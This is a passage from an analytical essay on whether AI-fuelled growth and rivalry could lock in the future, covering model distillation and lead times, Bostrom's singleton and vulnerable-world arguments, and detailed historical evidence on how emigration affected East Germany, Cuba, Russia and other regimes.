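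A lag of a few months is short compared with the decades countries took to copy earlier industrial technologies. The lag also shows how hard it would be to organize the effort Davidson describes. Amazon, an American company, gave away a model that would have been among the best in the world six months earlier.

But the effect of a three-month lag depends on how fast output grows. If a country's output doubled every year, a follower three months behind would have 16% less than the leader. If output doubled every month, the follower would have only an eighth as much. As growth sped up in Davidson's scenario, the lead could grow even if the delay stayed the same, and followers would have to keep shortening the delay to hold their share.

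Access to a good model doesn't provide the hardware to run it, either. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. In Sytsma's terms, Moonshot had a small gap in quality but a larger one in hardware. Releasing the model's weights lets other organizations run it on their own machines, which gets around Moonshot's shortage but wouldn't help in a worldwide one.

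One way to keep up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe the practice spreading from academic experiments into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from Alibaba. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

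Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, so it helps followers stay close to the leader more than it helps them overtake it. A determined leader could also make distillation harder, though sources disagree about how much that would achieve. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

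American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) treats the model's improvement as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend on copying answers. The improvement is some evidence of this, but Moonshot could have used material that it or others had collected earlier.

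The best evidence that a lead in AI can build on itself comes from Anthropic, a leading American developer. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

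This supports the claim that better AI helps to produce better AI, which is one part of the case for a positive λₓ. It doesn't show that the gap between developers is widening, because rivals can use AI in their research too. Raschka's figures suggest that they have kept up so far. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November 2026. If the leaders have sped up and the lag is about the same, the followers must have sped up too. The main caveat is that Raschka can only compare public models. A company's unreleased models may be further ahead, and those could give it the largest advantage in research.

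Anthropic also withholds some of its knowledge from rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. No government had to coordinate this secrecy, and a single company can guard its discoveries more easily than a country can.

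Davidson thinks it unlikely but plausible that even a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thinks capital probably wouldn't double that quickly just after AGI arrives, though he later came to think it more likely once AI had rapidly improved itself. The company's own government would also have to stay out of the way for those nine months, and few governments would ignore a company whose factories could soon produce more weapons than they could.

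## The case that rivalry itself fixes the future and that some unity is needed

Competition between powers can lead to a future that none of them wanted. If countries must match their rivals' most effective practices to survive, those practices spread whether or not anyone values them. Caplan and Somin want many governments because competition puts bad ones at a disadvantage. Other writers worry that competition also discourages anything that weakens a country, including much of what makes life good, and that only worldwide coordination could stop this.

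### Outcomes that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, MacAskill's co-author on *Beyond Existential Risk*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it, and neither does a market or an election that somebody set up for a purpose.

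His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Nobody chose this for humanity, and nobody could have, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents.

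Competition could fix the long-term future in a similar way if technology eventually stopped advancing. Whatever practices had won by then could stay dominant indefinitely, because no new invention would displace them. Competition could also change what people want, so even a generation that managed to stop competing would choose its future using values that competition had shaped.

Assadi's examples about the future are speculative. If digital minds did most of the world's work, they might evolve to concentrate better and care more about their jobs, and gradually lose everything that didn't help them work. In an extreme case, taken from Bostrom, they lose consciousness. Space settlers who used all their resources to spread further might crowd out those who wanted to use some for anything else. Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that, under certain conditions, the only remedy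 would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed.

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized this worry in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food leave more descendants, until no artists remain. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish, and that niceness might win if people were only 95% selfish. This is a good reply where people can notice and reward restraint, but it works less well for the rats, because a generous rat still has fewer descendants.

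Modern life seems to count against the idea that rivalry fixes the future, since countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi points out that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. He suggests that the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. Countries have it because people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out the practices that do worse at any one stage. Both conditions could end if growth stops.

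Another reason for doubt is that AI systems might be able to pursue any ultimate goal equally well, which Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers possible. If so, a society that values art could put off making it and compete just as hard as one that values conquest. Competition would still select for skill and caution, but much less for particular values.

An evolutionary future also does not quite fit the definition of lock-in used so far. If competition were always going to decide the outcome, a well-informed observer would have known the result all along, and no event would have narrowed the possibilities. For such a future to count as lock-in, the lock-in event would have to be the loss of the last real chance to coordinate, such as when rival groups leave for distant stars.

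### Dangers that need a common answer

Bostrom's case for unity rests on coordination as well as evolution. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else could qualify. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. If people created a singleton early enough, it could also stop one state from using a technological lead to take nearly everything.

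In his later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, civilization might not survive.

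Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

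Rivalry can be dangerous even when destruction isn't easy. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, two governments that both wanted peace might still go to war out of fear. Bostrom points out that the Cold War powers could have greatly reduced the risk of nuclear war, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by giving up most of their warheads. But after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

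### When winning and living well come apart

Bostrom agrees with much of the case against unity. He accepts that outside pressure can correct a state that goes bad but that a bad singleton would face none, and he writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad."

The two sides mostly agree about how rivalry works, but they differ over how often the winning societies are ones people would want to live in. The winners of the Cold War mostly were, because the freer countries were also richer and better armed, but the farming societies that won out over hunter-gatherers probably weren't. If free societies were the weaker ones, the pressure that brought down the Soviet Union would bring them down too. Well before that, a free country with a dangerous neighbour might adopt conscription, secrecy and mass surveillance to keep up.

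Farming took thousands of years to spread, so if the worry is slow evolution, the world could wait a long time before uniting. Uniting under a bad government might leave no second chance, which is a reason to wait, at least until groups start settling space beyond each other's reach. Black balls are a reason to act sooner, because, as Bostrom notes, the warning might come only hours or days before the danger, while international agreements can take decades. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for a few specific dangers and much weaker for a general world government.

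### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people choose the future in spite of competition.

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. It would have to last, though. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth can still support life.
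- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They monitored each other, with no outside enforcement.
- A strong defensive advantage would let each society ignore its competitors. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands in this way, because farmers couldn't reach them.

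The last of these needs no agreement. A group could compete hard until it was safe and then live as it liked, if it was willing to consume less in the meantime. But tyrannies would be just as safe, so the result could be a patchwork of partial lock-ins.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

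Assadi offers no estimates. With invented values of 80%, 70% and 60%, the result is about 34%. For three equal factors to bring it below 1%, each condition would need at least a 78% chance of appearing when the earlier ones had failed. The calculation leaves out extinction and takeover by AI, which would lower the overall figure. It also assumes inevitability, which is doubtful if AI can make very different values equally competitive.

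He shares Caplan's fear of a global tyranny and adds that a world government without competitors may decay, as old firms and legal systems often do. He suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

### Can a united world keep ways to change?

A singleton need not be uniform. Bostrom suggests that a good one might maintain different societies within it, to reduce the danger of everything going wrong at once. If people could move freely between these societies, they could still compare them and leave one for another, but, as Somin points out, they would have no refuge from the central government.

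Such arrangements last only as long as the centre is willing to keep them. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act was due to lapse after four years, and it forbade the cabinet to abolish parliament or the chamber that represented the German states. But within a year the government had abolished that chamber and the states' own parliaments. After four years, a parliament of Hitler's supporters renewed the act.

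The renewal also shows the weakness of commitments that expire. An expiry date helps because the arrangement ends if nobody acts, so its opponents don't have to organize a majority against it. But somebody has to decide whether to renew it. Suppose a world constitution lapses every 50 years unless the regions renew it. If the chance of renewal is 80% each time, the constitution has an 11% chance of surviving ten renewals. If the central government controls the regions and raises the chance of each renewal to 99.9%, the constitution has a 99% chance of surviving all ten.

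Expiry dates are better suited to powers than to prohibitions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This was probably wise, because a ban on dangerous weapons that might end on a known date gives every country a reason to prepare for that date. But little is lost if emergency police powers lapse and a legislature has to pass them again.

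AI might make it possible to stop the centre from abolishing the safeguards. Forethought's report describes institutions that only certain people's decisions could change. For example, AI systems could enforce a rule that voters decide all major questions, and refuse any order to cancel an election. A president who wanted to stay in office would have no soldiers willing to help. This would protect the safeguards better than a written constitution, because the people in power would no longer control enforcement.

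But the rule would have to define who counts as a voter, and if digital minds could vote, a faction might copy itself into a majority overnight. A mistake in the definition could last forever if voters can't amend it, but letting them amend everything would allow one majority to abolish voting for all later ones. Requiring large majorities in several successive elections would make abolishing voting harder, though still possible, and would also make honest mistakes harder to correct.

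### Narrow agreements and mutual restraint

Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to solve coordination problems where failure would devastate civilization, such as preventing wars between great powers and controlling black-ball technologies. It doesn't require a government with general powers, so states could go on disagreeing about taxes, religion and most other things. Treaties have sometimes worked on this scale, as when countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

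A treaty without an army behind it can't easily become a tyranny, but its members can cheat or leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Even honest bargaining is difficult when no one can enforce the parties' promises. In one of Assadi's examples, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they could divide the disputed resources accordingly instead of fighting. The second country may still refuse, because its rival could use its share to grow stronger and then demand more.

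Members could deposit large sums and forfeit them if they broke the agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties. Machines might also check compliance, but the parties would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write disarmament inspection software that looked harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

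A narrow agreement can also intrude deeply on people's lives. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would need the means to stop such people. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. A country that refused in order to protect privacy would endanger all the others, so nobody could escape surveillance by moving abroad.

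Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must approve before it can operate. That protects people only while the parties stay independent, and a government that gained control of all of them would control the whole system. He gives no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth the risk.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an order that avoids both anarchy and a dominant centre. In this order, which he calls "negarchy", the members bind one another so that none can dominate and no ruler stands over them all. He thinks people need protection from their own government as much as from foreign ones. One of his main examples is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army.

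This arrangement answers the worry about abolition better than the German one did, because the American states could have resisted an attempt to abolish them. But the limits on the centre also helped to protect slavery in the South for more than seventy years. When the Southern states tried to leave to keep it, the federal government raised a huge army and stopped them. A worldwide version would face the same difficulty with members that oppress their own people. It would also work only if no member became strong enough to ignore the rest, and Davidson and Sytsma think AI might make one that strong.

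## Does emigration weaken an entrenched regime or relieve it?

Somin's case against a world government assumes that governments behave better when people can leave them. The idea goes back at least to 1778, when the French statesman Turgot predicted in a letter that America, by taking in the oppressed, would force European governments to be just (quoted in Hirschman 1978, *Exit, Voice, and the State*). But a government may be glad to see its critics go. East Germany spent almost thirty years choosing who could leave, and collapsed soon after it lost that control. Evidence from other countries is also mixed, and the effect seems to depend on who leaves, how suddenly, where they go, and whether they stay in touch with home.

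### Why leaving can silence protest

Hirschman first developed his theory of exit and voice for firms, whose customers can switch to a competitor (exit) or complain (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice, and he argued that each can weaken the other. Exit can weaken voice because the customers who care most about quality, and who would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave.

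Hirschman's best-known example is a failing public school. The parents most likely to press for improvements move their children to private schools, so the school loses its most effective critics while keeping most of its pupils. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, he wrote that the people who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to create "some limited opportunities for exit" for critics who make them uncomfortable.

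The third part of the theory is loyalty, an attachment that makes people stay and push for change when they could leave. Loyalty gives voice time to work, and the possibility that even loyal members will eventually leave gives their complaints some weight. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that people make two separate choices, whether to leave and whether to speak up. They can protest on their way out, or stay and keep quiet. This matters a great deal under a dictatorship, where most people keep quiet, because an emigrant might have become a protester by staying but might also never have spoken up.

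When Hirschman applied the theory to states, he found cases in which exit had almost replaced politics. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families who disliked a chief joined another band, so no chief became very powerful and nobody built institutions for settling disputes. He thought emigration had also reduced protest in nineteenth-century Europe, because many actual or potential socialists and anarchists left for America. A study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher.

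Relief of this kind doesn't always preserve the old order. Many of the countries people were leaving also extended the right to vote, and Hirschman conjectures that their rulers found this safer once so many discontented people had gone. This is hard to test because industrialization could explain both the emigration and the reforms.

Exit can also mean moving money abroad. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay, because it let merchants move their wealth abroad unseen and so made arbitrary seizures by kings less effective. Hirschman accepts that this was once a useful restraint, but observes that the rich now often move money abroad to fight off taxes and social reforms. So exit can help entrench an unequal order if the people who benefit from that order can leave most easily.

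Emigration can weaken a regime. Every departure is evidence that somebody would rather give up a home, a job and friends than stay. Emigrants are often young and skilled, so the economy suffers. They tell their families about life abroad, and some organize against the government from there. The money they send home can make their families less dependent on the state, though it also brings in foreign currency and relieves poverty that might otherwise cause unrest.

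Governments that notice the damage from emigration can respond in different ways. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year. People who had called emigration a safety valve began to compare the country to a haemophiliac, and in 1958 the government adopted a national plan to attract industry. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman isn't sure whether the plan worked or there were fewer jobs in Britain. East Germany faced a similar loss and closed its border.

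### Choosing who could leave East Germany

Between 1949 and 1961, 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West, about 15% of the population. At that rate, ignoring births and deaths, the country would have lost half its people in about fifty years. The government at first let people leave, partly to rid itself of "fascist remnants". In 1952 it made leaving illegal and closed the border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin until the government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961.

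The Berlin Wall did not end emigration. From 1962 to 1988 the East German government let out an average of 25,000 people a year, more than five times as many as escaped without permission. West Germany gave all of them citizenship automatically, and in about 5% of cases it also paid a ransom. The East German government sometimes expelled people too, but this could backfire, as in 1976, when it refused to let the singer Wolf Biermann back in and a wave of artists and intellectuals applied to follow him.

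Releasing critics had clear advantages over jailing them. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2022) argues that political prisons made protest more likely because they were visible evidence of arbitrary rule, dissidents met each other inside, and former prisoners had the standing to lead. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, asked his colleagues why they shouldn't let political prisoners leave, since they were "eating our food".

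But if dissidents got exit permits, anyone who wanted to go West had a reason to become one, and the government would lose people it wanted to keep. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) argues that the government dealt with this by punishing people for applying. Officials first pressed applicants to withdraw and sometimes offered them better housing. Those who persisted could expect to be watched and fired, and were occasionally imprisoned. People with mild grievances gave up, and the government learned which of the others were too determined to win over.

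To test this, they drew a random sample of files from the East Berlin archive of exit applications for 1980 to 1989. The sample contained 540 applicants and more than 20,000 pages. Officials approved 29% of first applications, and 54% of the applicants eventually got permission to leave. About a fifth of first-time applicants had actively opposed the regime, for example by protesting, joining a dissident group or contacting a Western embassy.

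| First-time applicants | Approval | Surveillance or prison for applying |
|---|---|---|
| Active opponents, compared with others | 12 percentage points more likely | 15.5 points more likely |
| People over 60, compared with younger people | about 60%, against 25% | much less likely |
| Professionals, compared with the unemployed | less than half as likely | 18 points less likely |

The government let opponents and pensioners leave while holding on to people with valuable jobs. Opposition's effect on approval was nearly three times as large for fourth and later applications as for first ones, which fits the idea that officials were looking for people who would never give up.

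The selection was far from precise, though, since these figures imply that only about a quarter of the people approved at the first attempt were known opponents. The sample also covers only one city, where the government was most worried about unrest, and we can't tell from it whether the country became more stable as a result.

### How permits created more applicants

Lueders, in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, studies how emigration from East Germany affected the people who stayed. In 1983 the country was nearly bankrupt, and West Germany offered it two loans of a billion marks each on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement, was also pressing East Germany for concessions. The East German government responded by letting people with relatives abroad apply to join them. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to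 57,600 in 1984, and over two years about 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate.

At first, this seemed to work. Opposition groups lost so many members in 1984 that some could hardly function. To measure the wider effect, Lueders uses the state's crime database to compare counties with high and low emigration in 1984. The following year, illegal border crossings and attempts fell by about 15% in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and other political crimes by about 13%.

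From 1987 the effect on border crimes reversed. Averaged over all the years after the wave, these crimes rose by more than 200% in high-emigration counties relative to the others, and petitions to the government about exit visas rose by about 50%. Emigrants gave the people they left behind a contact in the West and showed them that defying the state could get them out. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain the rise, because successful escapes increased too.

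Ordinary crime stayed about 9% lower where more people had left, but this result disappears when Lueders adjusts for population, so there may just have been fewer people to commit crimes. The evidence that emigration removed troublemakers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made others want to leave.

An internal government report estimated that each permitted departure generated one or two new applicants. Multiplying that number by the share of applicants officials eventually approve gives the number of further departures each one directly causes. With East Berlin's 54% approval rate and one new applicant per departure, that number is 0.54, so 100 departures lead to about 117 more before the process dies out. With two new applicants, it is 1.08, and the flow keeps growing until officials approve fewer people. Both inputs are rough, but they suggest that the government could not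 keep approving applicants at that rate without risking ever more departures. It cut approvals after 1984.

Demand to leave also depended on conditions abroad, which a regime can't control the way it controls exit permits. Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, found that East Germany jailed more people for trying to cross the border as economic opportunities in West Germany improved. They compared occupations, since prospects in the West improved more for some than for others.

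### Flight and protest in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary's reforming communist government began to take down the fence on its border with Austria, and in September it let East Germans cross. Thousands more took refuge in West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, said he would "not shed a single tear" for people who wanted to leave, which was the right attitude for his regime if the safety-valve theory is correct.

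In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate joined the demonstrations that followed Monday prayers at a church and chanted "We want out". Others began to answer "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that this slogan could also mean "You won't get rid of us". Many reformers thought the emigrants were deserting them, and one reform group published an appeal begging people to stay.

The crowds still grew. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the security forces did not shoot. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker 1993), which examines how flight and demonstrations together brought the regime down, puts the number of demonstrators at 300,000 in Leipzig on 23 October and more than half a million in East Berlin on 4 November.

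On 9 November the party's leaders tried to slow the exodus by promising freer travel while still requiring people to apply for passports. A spokesman announced the change as if it took effect at once, and huge crowds went to the Wall. The government lost control of the border that night while still trying to get rid of its critics. Officers at one checkpoint received orders to let the more aggressive people through and stamp their papers so that they couldn't come back.

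In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revised his theory in response. He had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in 1989 flight and protest grew together and reinforced each other. The sociologist Detlef Pollack had pointed out this contradiction in Leipzig.

The main difference from earlier years was probably publicity. People with permits had usually left unnoticed, but in 1989 people left in crowds and everybody knew. Those still at home could see that many others shared their discontent and that the state could no longer stop them from acting on it. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the exodus gave protesters a focal point, something everyone could rally around without an organizer. He suggests that protest against very tightly controlled regimes needs a trigger like this from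 outside the political system. Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, sees leaving together as a form of collective action, and often the only one open to ordinary people.

Pfaff and the sociologist Hyojoung Kim had tested this with data on emigration and protest in East German counties, in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003). They expected emigration to encourage protest by signaling discontent, but also to hinder it by breaking up the friendships and groups through which people organize. They found that protest was generally greatest where emigration was moderate, and smaller where few people or a great many left.

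Research on the years before the revolution provides more evidence that emigration relieved the regime. Counties that lost more people during the 1980s tended to have smaller protests in 1989. But comparing counties can't measure the effect of a signal that reached the whole country at once. A town might lose its best organizers to Hamburg, and its remaining residents might still protest because the news from Hungary had convinced everyone that the regime was finished. So these studies probably measure how emigration weakens protest locally better than how it encourages protest nationally.

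Emigration was not the only cause of the collapse. East Germans rose up in June 1953, when they could still leave through Berlin, and Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev did not send tanks. Hungary opened its border partly because Soviet control over the region had loosened, which also made it safer to protest. East Germany was unusually vulnerable because a richer and freer German state next door offered citizenship to all East Germans, so it was unclear whether East Germany could survive liberal reform.

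### Sweden, Moldova and Italy

A quarter of Sweden's population left during the great emigration to America. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz study how this affected the places that people left. To isolate the effect of emigration, they use severe frosts in the 1860s, which ruined harvests and started early waves of emigration, especially where it was cheap to reach a port. Relatives and neighbours then followed for decades. Comparing areas with high and low emigration directly could be misleading, since poor or badly run areas might have had both more emigrants and more protest.

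Areas that lost more people for this reason later had larger labour movements, more strikes and higher voter turnout. They also spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt inclusive local institutions. One plausible explanation is that workers could demand more because they could move to America if they lost their jobs. This is nearly the opposite of Hirschman's account of the same period. Both could be right if the most militant people left and those who remained had more bargaining power.

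In Moldova, a financial crisis in 1998 set off mass emigration, to Western Europe from some communities and to Russia from others. *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (Barsbai et al., 2017) compares how these communities voted. Support for the governing Communist Party fell where more people had left for Western Europe, and the paper concludes that emigration contributed to the party's loss of power in 2009. Emigration to Russia did not have this effect. If emigration mattered only because it removed voters, the destination should have made much less difference, so the more likely cause is the ideas and information that emigrants sent home.

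Italy after the 2008 financial crisis looks more like Hirschman's failing school. In *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?* (2017), Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri study emigration between 2010 and 2014. They use where each municipality's earlier emigrants had settled to predict how many people it would lose, so that their estimates don't simply reflect local misgovernment driving people out. Municipalities with more emigration ended up with fewer young people, women and graduates among their politicians. They also had lower turnout and more support for established parties, and the authorities were more likely to dismiss their councils for inefficiency or corruption.

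These studies are better evidence of how emigration affects politics than of whether regimes survive it, because neither Italy nor Sweden was an entrenched dictatorship. Emily Sellars argues in *Emigration and Collective Action* (2019) that the option to leave can undermine organizing even among people who would rather stay, because a movement is less likely to succeed if its potential members can leave.

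Michael Miller and Margaret Peters test the effect on dictatorships more directly in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), using half a century of data on migration between countries. They estimate how many people would leave each country, and where they would go, using geography and economic conditions that its rulers couldn't easily change. Autocracies whose emigrants would mostly go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Higher expected emigration for economic reasons made autocracies more likely to survive. The results are averages across many countries, and democracies differ from other destinations in wealth as well as politics, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from democratic ideas. But the pattern agrees with the evidence from Moldova.

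### When leaving is costly

If easy exit weakens protest, making exit harder might strengthen it. The political scientist Luis Medina imagines a dictator who wants to raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy a substitute, so people who normally avoid politics may decide they have to resist. People who can't move away also tend to know their neighbours better, which helps them organize.

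This suggests that a government feels the most pressure when leaving is either very easy, so it has to please people to keep them, or almost impossible, so people have to fight for improvements where they are. In between, the best-placed critics leave, but too few people go to frighten anyone in power, and those who stay put up with things. Reforms that make leaving only slightly easier could therefore make a government less responsive.

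Formal models such as Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* tend to support the other half of this picture, since members in his model gain influence because leaders want to keep them from leaving. East Germany's permits fit the middle case well, at least until 1989. Italy fits less well, because moving within the European Union is about as easy as emigration gets, and the municipalities that lost the most people still became worse governed. A mayor doesn't necessarily lose anything when a dissatisfied graduate moves to London, and may find it easier to get re-elected.

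The claim that trapped people will protest also depends on protest not being too dangerous. North Koreans have almost no chance of leaving, yet they don't protest, because the regime could punish their whole families. Blocking exit can strengthen voice where complaint is fairly safe, as in a school district or a democracy, but under a totalitarian regime it may only leave people with no way to respond.

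### Why Cuba and Russia did not go the way of East Germany

A government can survive sudden mass emigration, as Cuba's did in 1980. That year about 10,000 Cubans who wanted to leave occupied the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana. Fidel Castro opened the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 people left by boat for the United States within a few months. They included the people from the embassy, several thousand current and former political prisoners, and some criminals and mentally ill people the government wanted to get rid of. Other Cubans could generally go only if American relatives came to collect them. The government had mobs beat people who applied to leave and throw eggs at them, and one witness recalled his teacher telling the class to vandalize applicants' homes after school.

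The Mariel boatlift was about as sudden as East Germany's exodus, and the emigrants also went to a rich democracy. But Castro had opened the port himself and could close it again, so Cubans who stayed could conclude that many others were unhappy but had no reason to think the state was losing control. Cuban exiles have since organized effectively and won American support, but as Michel and colleagues point out, overthrowing a government is much harder from abroad. The regime was still in power more than four decades after the boatlift.

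Russia kept its borders mostly open after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Several hundred thousand people left that year, many of them in the weeks after the government began calling up reservists in September. The emigrants were generally younger, better educated and more opposed to the war than the people who stayed. The economy lost skilled workers, but no movement like Leipzig's followed. Before the war, officials had been pushing opposition leaders abroad because they thought the Soviet Union had let too few of its dissidents leave.

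The Russian emigration showed little about the state's weakness, since the state hadn't tried to stop most of those who left. Many went to countries such as Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey, which didn't offer them automatic citizenship as West Germany had for East Germans. Protesting had also become very dangerous, with long prison sentences for criticizing the war. It is too early to know the longer-term effects. East Germany's 1984 emigration wave took about three years to increase unrest, and most Russian emigrants can still talk to their families every day.

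That contact may matter more in the long run than the departures. Moldovans who had gone west seem to have changed how people voted at home, and East German emigrants gave the next applicants a reason and a way to leave. A regime that wants relief without these effects has to weaken the ties or make them risky, for instance by watching exiles and harassing their relatives.

Regimes may also get better at choosing whom to release. To do this, East Germany needed interviews, informants and paper files, and after 1983 Mielke personally had to approve almost every opponent's departure. Michel and colleagues expect governments to use social media and other digital records to decide who should get a passport. A government that could identify its few hundred most dangerous critics might let them go quietly and avoid the large waves of departures from which other East Germans learned how to leave.

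A regime can use emigration to get rid of dissidents only if another country will take them. A world government would have nowhere to send them, so it would have to win over, tolerate, imprison or kill them.

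## Does sight of life abroad undermine closed regimes?

Foreign television, radio and websites let people compare their country with others without leaving it. The best studies of East Germany suggest that Western television made young people there slightly happier with communism, and they find no sign that it spread protest. This contrasts with the view, held by many scholars and politicians, that such comparisons helped to end communism in Eastern Europe. News from abroad seems to have mattered mainly when it contradicted an official lie that people cared about or showed them that a government like theirs had just given way.

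Such news could threaten a regime in three ways:

- Comparison: people learn that life is better elsewhere.
- Information: they learn what their own government hides from them, such as a massacre or the number of people fleeing.
- Demonstration: they see that people under a similar government have risen up and won.

One broadcast can do all of these, but comparison might take decades to turn people against their rulers, while demonstration can bring crowds into the streets within weeks.

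### Why a revolt next door can spread

The economist Timur Kuran published the best-known explanation of that speed in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened. He wanted to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. In September 1977 the CIA thought the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

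Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, answers that people who hate a government usually hide it while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many others hate it too. In his model, a person sides publicly with the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

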